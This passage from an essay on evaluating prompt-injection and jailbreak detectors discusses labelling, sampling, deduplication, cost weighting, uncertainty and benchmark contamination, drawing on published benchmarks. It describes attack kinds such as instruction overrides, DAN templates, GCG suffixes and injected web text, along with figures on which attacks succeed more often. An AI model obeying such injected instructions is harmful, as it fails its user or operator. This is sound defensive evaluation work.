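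Akhi generated the prompts and therefore knew the intent behind them. Someone who labels real web pages has to guess, and guessing is especially hard with the defensive instructions that site owners write. It is easier to judge what would happen if the model obeyed. An operator could use three labels:

- **Attack:** Obeying would make the system fail its user or operator. This includes a copyright notice that tells the model to return random numbers, even if the site owner only wants to deter scrapers.
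- **Harmless:** The text doesn't try to redirect the system, or obeying would hurt nobody. Examples are a request not to train on the page and a tutorial that quotes an injection.
- **Disputed:** Obeying would work against the user but serve a reasonable purpose. One example is the job advert that tells AI assistants to start an application with "I AM A BOT".

Testers should report separately how often a detector flags disputed texts. Counting these texts as attacks would raise a detector's score for blocking a site owner's reasonable requests, and counting them as harmless would lower its score for protecting the user.

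These choices affect published scores. Biswas left out some of the injections in BIPIA, such as instructions to recommend a book, because a detector is arguably right to label them safe. A tester who kept them would probably report more misses for the same detector. Putting them in a separate group with a low weight seems better than leaving them out, since they still come from somebody with no authority over the agent.

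Labels in public datasets may also follow a different definition. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) warns that many datasets mix injections with requests for toxic or political content that use no attack technique. HiddenLayer describes the deepset data as mostly attempts to provoke politically biased answers, while *PIDS-Bench* describes it as coming from real deployments. Both descriptions could be true, but an operator should read a sample of the data before relying on either.

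### Collecting attacks that the current detector misses

Logs of blocked messages are the easiest source of attacks, but they contain only what the current detector catches. To find the rest, reviewers have to read some of the messages it let through.

Suppose a detector flags 500 messages in a month and passes a million. Reviewers read all 500 flagged messages and find 400 attacks. They also read a random sample of 10,000 messages that passed and find three more. Each message in the sample stands for 100, so the detector probably missed about 300 attacks. That puts its TPR at about 57%, rather than the 100% it would appear to be without the sample.

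Three attacks are too few for a precise estimate, and the true TPR could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 87%. Reviewers could find more attacks for the same effort by reading extra messages that a different kind of detector flags, but they would need to correct the TPR estimate for the uneven sampling.

An operator without logs has to start with public data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) favours public datasets over newly generated prompts, partly to avoid building in the researchers' assumptions about how attackers write. But its sources include AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so it still relies partly on earlier researchers' assumptions. Records of real attacks on a similar system would be a better starting point.

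### Removing copies without losing the counts

A tester should group attacks that share a template, keep one or a few examples from each group, and record how many times each template appeared. For jailbreaks, this requires separating the reusable part of the prompt from the harmful request. Piet and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a few examples and had it make this separation for one of their detectors. It was right 95% of the time.

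Counting the copies of each attack template makes it possible to score a detector both by message and by template. In a test set of 1,000 attacks, 900 might be copies of one template and 100 might be unique. If each unique attack counts as its own template, a detector that catches the copied template and 40 of the unique attacks catches 94% of messages but only 41% of templates. The score by message estimates current protection, while the score by template is a better guide to how the detector will perform when people start copying a new attack.

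Operators must also decide whether to count messages or senders. The two counts can rank jailbreak templates differently, as they did for Narotica and DAN in WildChat. Counting messages is better if every successful attempt does separate damage, while counting senders is better if most of the damage comes from each attacker's first success.

### Splitting by date and source

Testers should train a detector on data from before a cut-off date and test it on later attacks, because it will face newer attacks in use. Some attack templates will appear both before and after the cut-off because people keep copying them. This overlap is realistic, but testers should report results separately for templates that first appeared after the cut-off.

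Paraphrases and disguised copies made by researchers overlap only because of how somebody built the dataset. *PIDS-Bench* groups all variants of a source text before dividing the data, so they stay on the same side of the split. A tester should also hold out whole sources of data, as in leave-one-dataset-out testing.

### Sorting attacks by technique

Many attacks combine techniques, so the rule for sorting them can change each category's weight. *PIDS-Bench* used six categories and checked them in a fixed order, starting with direct overrides, so a role-play script that begins by telling the model to ignore its instructions counts as an override. When two people sorted 150 of the attacks by hand, they agreed on 81%.

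An operator should use the same rule for classifying attacks in the test set and in the logs that supply the weights. Otherwise, a role-play script might count as role-play in one and as an override in the other. Labels from published papers also need care, because papers can use different names for the same attack. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, found 29 names for GCG in 376 papers.

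Harmless text should also be tested in separate groups. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses one test for deliberately difficult harmless prompts and another for more standard ones. Mixing them would make it hard to tell whether a high false-positive rate came from rare prompts that look like attacks or from ordinary messages.

### Weighting by cost

The weights can also reflect expected loss, which the previous section described:

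weight = share of attacks × chance that a missed attack works × cost if it works

After calculating this for every technique, the tester divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

This also helps with HiddenLayer's complaint that many datasets contain too many weak versions of the DAN prompt. If the operator's model always refuses them, their weight should be close to zero. They are still useful to keep in the set because the operator might later switch to a weaker model.

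In the example with detectors A and B, suppose missed attacks of every kind are equally likely to succeed. With the real shares of each kind, A is the better choice only if a successful suffix attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as any other successful attack. An operator can judge whether that is plausible without estimating the harms precisely.

### Uncertainty in small groups

Rare techniques often have few examples, which makes a detector's TPR on them unreliable. If a detector catches 15 of 20 attacks, its TPR is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. If it catches 150 of 200, the interval runs from about 69% to 80%.

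A small group doesn't always make the overall score unreliable, because a rare technique also has a small weight. If the weights are known and the examples are independent, the standard error of the overall TPR is:

√(sum over all groups of weight² × TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ number of examples)

With 100 examples of each technique, B's score of 0.89 has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from plain overrides. Dividing the same 400 examples into 262 overrides, 78 role-plays, 53 encodings and 7 suffixes would give the most precise score, with a margin of about 2.6 points. But the tester would learn very little from seven suffixes about how well B handles them. Groups of equal size are therefore a good default, since they reduce overall precision only slightly and let the tester report each technique separately.

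Copies make the true uncertainty larger than this formula gives, because 100 versions of one template are not 100 independent examples. *PIDS-Bench* estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from the test data thousands of times and measuring how much the score varies. When a test set has many copies, a tester should draw all versions of a template together instead of drawing individual messages.

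Some groups in a test set are too small to give a useful score. When a detector has fewer than ten misses in a group, Biswas doesn't report its average confidence in those misses. Akhi treats results on multilingual prompts as only indicative because there were eight attacks and eight harmless prompts. Publishing the counts for each group lets readers judge whether its score is useful.

### When the frequencies are unknown

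An operator who can't estimate the weights may still be able to set limits on them. Suppose that overrides make up 60–90% of attacks, role-play 5–30%, and encodings and suffixes at most 10% each. B's score is lowest when suffixes and encodings have their maximum shares, overrides have their minimum, and role-play makes up the remaining 20%. The same method gives the other limits in this table.

| What the operator knows | A's possible TPR | B's possible TPR |
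|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mix | 10–98% | 30–95% |
| The limits above | 14–28% | 80–93% |

With these limits, B is better for every mix. If the two ranges had overlapped, one detector could still have been better for every mix, because both would face the same attackers. The tester should then compare the detectors on the same mixes and check whether the better choice changes at some point, as it did at a 51% share of suffixes in the original example.

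A benchmark's developers can't know what mix of attacks each user faces. They should publish the TPR and number of examples for each technique, because readers can't reweight a single overall score to match their own mix.

### Thresholds and real traffic

Operators should set the threshold using their system's own harmless traffic (see the section on false alarms), but raw logs also contain attacks. Suppose an operator wants a 0.1% FPR and uses 100,000 logged messages, including 300 attacks. If the operator sets the threshold to flag the 100 highest-scoring messages, all 100 could be attacks. The FPR would then be zero, and the detector would miss the other 200 attacks. Reviewers should therefore read the highest-scoring messages and remove the attacks before the operator sets the threshold.

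Operators also need to set a new threshold whenever they retrain a detector. *PIDS-Bench* trained the same DeBERTa model five times, changing only the random seed, and the threshold that gave the best F1 score on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.90.

F1 can also make a useless rule look good when a test contains many attacks. In Akhi's test set, 66% of the prompts are attacks, so flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 79.5%, compared with 77.9% for Akhi's trained classifier. Reporting the TPR and FPR separately avoids this problem.

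### Keeping adaptive attacks separate

An adaptive test needs its own score because its attacks don't have a natural frequency. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) started with 2,000 attacks on a Gemma model, of which 335 worked, then replaced 234 of the failed attacks with stronger variants, which raised the number of successes to 569. The paper says these figures don't estimate how often attacks occur or succeed naturally. The resulting set can still be used to test how well a detector handles stronger attacks, but the overall attack success rate depends on how many attacks the researchers replaced.

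The researchers made the variants only from attacks in the training data and did not change the validation and test sources. Testers who use adaptive attacks to improve a detector should do the same, and should create new adaptive attacks for the final test.

### How quickly a test set ages

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained it every week, using its own predictions as labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged version.

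The results suggest that jailbreaks changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up, but they may overstate how well it handles new templates. About 3,000 of the dataset's 3,900 jailbreaks came from just 76 templates, so many of the later prompts reused templates from earlier months. The dataset had no prompts made with GCG or with AutoDAN, an automated method that writes readable jailbreaks, and the retrained detector caught only 12% of GCG prompts and 9% of AutoDAN prompts.

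An operator should add newly collected attacks to the test set on a regular schedule, and sooner after an unfamiliar attack succeeds. If the operator saves a dated copy of each version, they can run an old detector on the old and new sets to see how much the attacks have changed. They can also run the old and new detectors on the new set to see how much the detector has improved.

### PromptShield and the kind of application

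*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) bases its benchmark on where the detector will be used. It divides requests into conversational ones, which a person sends straight to a model, and application-structured ones, which combine a developer's instructions with other data. It counts all conversational requests as free of injections because users rarely attack themselves. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are an exception, since they put a company's instructions into the user's own message.

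This division can change which detector is better. Jacob and colleagues trained one version of their detector with conversational data and one without it, then set both to flag 0.05% of harmless application requests. The version trained without conversations caught more attacks (71% compared with 54%) but also flagged more harmless conversations (0.32% compared with 0.06%). A developer protecting one application would prefer that version, while a company that screens all of its chatbot traffic might prefer the other.

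Jacob and colleagues left out GCG and other optimised attacks because they take a lot of computation. This choice fits the records of real attacks, but the attacks they kept are less realistic. Prompts that people wrote for the HackAPrompt contest appear only in the training data, and all the attacks in the test data use research templates. To make the test harder, the researchers used different source datasets from those in training and a new set of phrases for linking an injection to the text before it. Their best detector caught 65% of these attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 9% for Prompt Guard. This is good evidence that the detector can recognise new versions of familiar templates, but it doesn't show how well the detector would do against improvised attacks.

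They also chose the thresholds using the test data, and acknowledge that they should have used validation data. They removed any message from LMSYS-Chat-1M that a moderation tool gave a toxicity score of 1% or more. This keeps out many jailbreaks, but it also makes the harmless messages tamer than real traffic.

### Laboratory tasks and real applications

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested every combination of three things:

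- **Target task:** seven laboratory tasks and 30 sets of instructions from real custom versions of ChatGPT
- **Injected task:** 86 tasks that models' usage policies allow and 99 that they forbid
- **Attack instruction:** five simple templates and 16 complex instructions, including jailbreaks and GCG

This made 143,745 queries. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on Llama 3.

| What varied | Success rates |
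|---|---|
| Target task | Laboratory 12%, real application 32% |
| Injected task | Allowed 48%, forbidden 13% |
| Attack instruction | Simple 40%, complex 25% |

Cui and colleagues suggest that real applications were more vulnerable because their instructions are often broad, so an injected task can look like another request from the user. A benchmark that contains only narrow laboratory tasks could underestimate the damage from missed attacks. However, only the applications' instructions came from real use. The injected tasks and attack instructions came from research datasets and an online game, so the results can't show how often real attackers use each kind.

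Their overall averages also depend on the mix of simple and complex instructions. In a smaller test without defences, 41.1% of attacks with simple instructions and 26.4% of those with complex ones succeeded on Llama 3. The overall rate was 29.9% because 16 of the 21 instructions were complex. If 90% of real attacks used simple instructions, the overall rate would be 39.6%.

Weights matter even more for the one detector they tested, InjecGuard, an earlier version of PIGuard. It missed 19% of attacks overall, but more than 70% of those that used one of four instructions. For most of the other instructions, it missed almost none. Its miss rate against real attackers could therefore be close to zero or above 70%, depending on which instructions they prefer.

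### An audit of what benchmarks cover

Iyer and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks wanted to find out which attacks benchmarks leave out. They used Gemini to extract attacks from 932 papers, sorted these into 401 types, and added 106 more types that they thought were possible. They arranged the resulting 507 types in a grid with four targets, such as stealing information, and six techniques, such as persuasion.

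HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together covered at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, added none. But those six cells contain about 80% of the attack types, because researchers have concentrated on the same areas. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure because the number of types in a cell reflects research attention more than danger. Their criticism is fair, but counting every cell equally is also arbitrary, and neither figure measures how often real attackers use these methods.

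The audit is also inconsistent. It says the three main benchmarks share no cells, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two. It also lists no attack types from the literature in one of those two cells, stealing information through indirect injection, even though both benchmarks test it. The boundaries between cells are evidently hard to apply. When the researchers had Claude reclassify 200 attacks, its labels matched Gemini's for 80.5% of them.

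The grid is still useful for finding omissions. None of the six benchmarks covers service disruption, which includes wasting a system's resources and distracting it from its task. More than half of the web instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by getting them to produce garbage. An operator whose agent reads web pages would therefore need to add attacks of this kind to the test set.

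The table compares four designs. None of them uses weights that estimate how often a real system receives each attack.

| Design | What it is best for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | Separating chatbots from other applications | Test attacks all come from templates |
| Cui and colleagues | Seeing how the application and task affect success | Equal weight for every combination |
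| *PIDS-Bench* | Separating different kinds of detector error | No adaptive or multi-turn attacks |
| Iyer and colleagues | Finding missing kinds of attack | Counts research topics, not real attacks |

### Sharing logs without exposing users

The best source of weights is the traffic of large AI companies, but Piet and colleagues say privacy restrictions make it infeasible to test on that traffic directly. Chat logs can contain medical questions, company documents and passwords. Removing names may not be enough, because a long conversation can identify a person in other ways.

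Companies could share useful information without publishing conversations. For example, they could report how many messages used each technique in a month and how many users sent them, along with the text of any template that many unrelated people had sent. Requiring a minimum number of senders would help keep private messages out of the published templates, but it would also hide rare attacks, so companies would have to report how many attacks this rule excluded.

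A company could also run other people's detectors on its own logs and publish only the TPR and FPR for each group. The logs would never leave its systems, but outsiders would have to trust its labels. An independent reviewer could reduce this problem by checking a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. hireEZ's cooperation with the résumé study shows that companies can give researchers access to sensitive material when both benefit from the results.

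Companies also keep logs secret for security. A list of attacks that recently got past a detector would help attackers, so it makes sense to withhold it until the company has fixed the problem. This argument is much weaker for the overall mix of techniques. People who build test sets would learn a lot from knowing that most attackers copy instruction overrides, and attackers would learn little from it.

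### When a published test set becomes training data

HiddenLayer argues that public datasets soon become outdated because developers train detectors on them, which inflates the detectors' measured detection rates. The company sells security products and recommends hiring firms like itself, but the problem is real. If every detector's training data included the 54 common web templates, a high score on them would no longer show that a detector could recognise a new template. Training on them would still protect users, so the right response is to change the test rather than discourage the training.

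Jacob and colleagues tried to confirm that several existing detectors had not been trained on the data in their benchmark. They then published the benchmark, so testers will have to repeat that check for every newer detector. Developers don't always disclose their training data, and some may accidentally include a test set when they combine public collections.

Keeping a test set private prevents detectors from training on it, but then outsiders can't check its labels or repeat its results. *PIDS-Bench* instead provides fixed public files with checksums, which are short codes that reveal any later change. Everyone can therefore use the same data, but the attacks will become less representative of real ones each year, and a checksum can't show whether a detector has trained on them.

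The organisers would do better to publish one fixed set for comparing detectors and keep a second set private. To make the sets comparable, they could group the same pool of recent attacks by template and randomly assign each group to one set. Detectors should get similar scores on the two sets at first. If a later detector does much better on the public set, it was probably trained on that set or on close copies. The organisers could then publish the private set for others to inspect and replace it with newly collected attacks.
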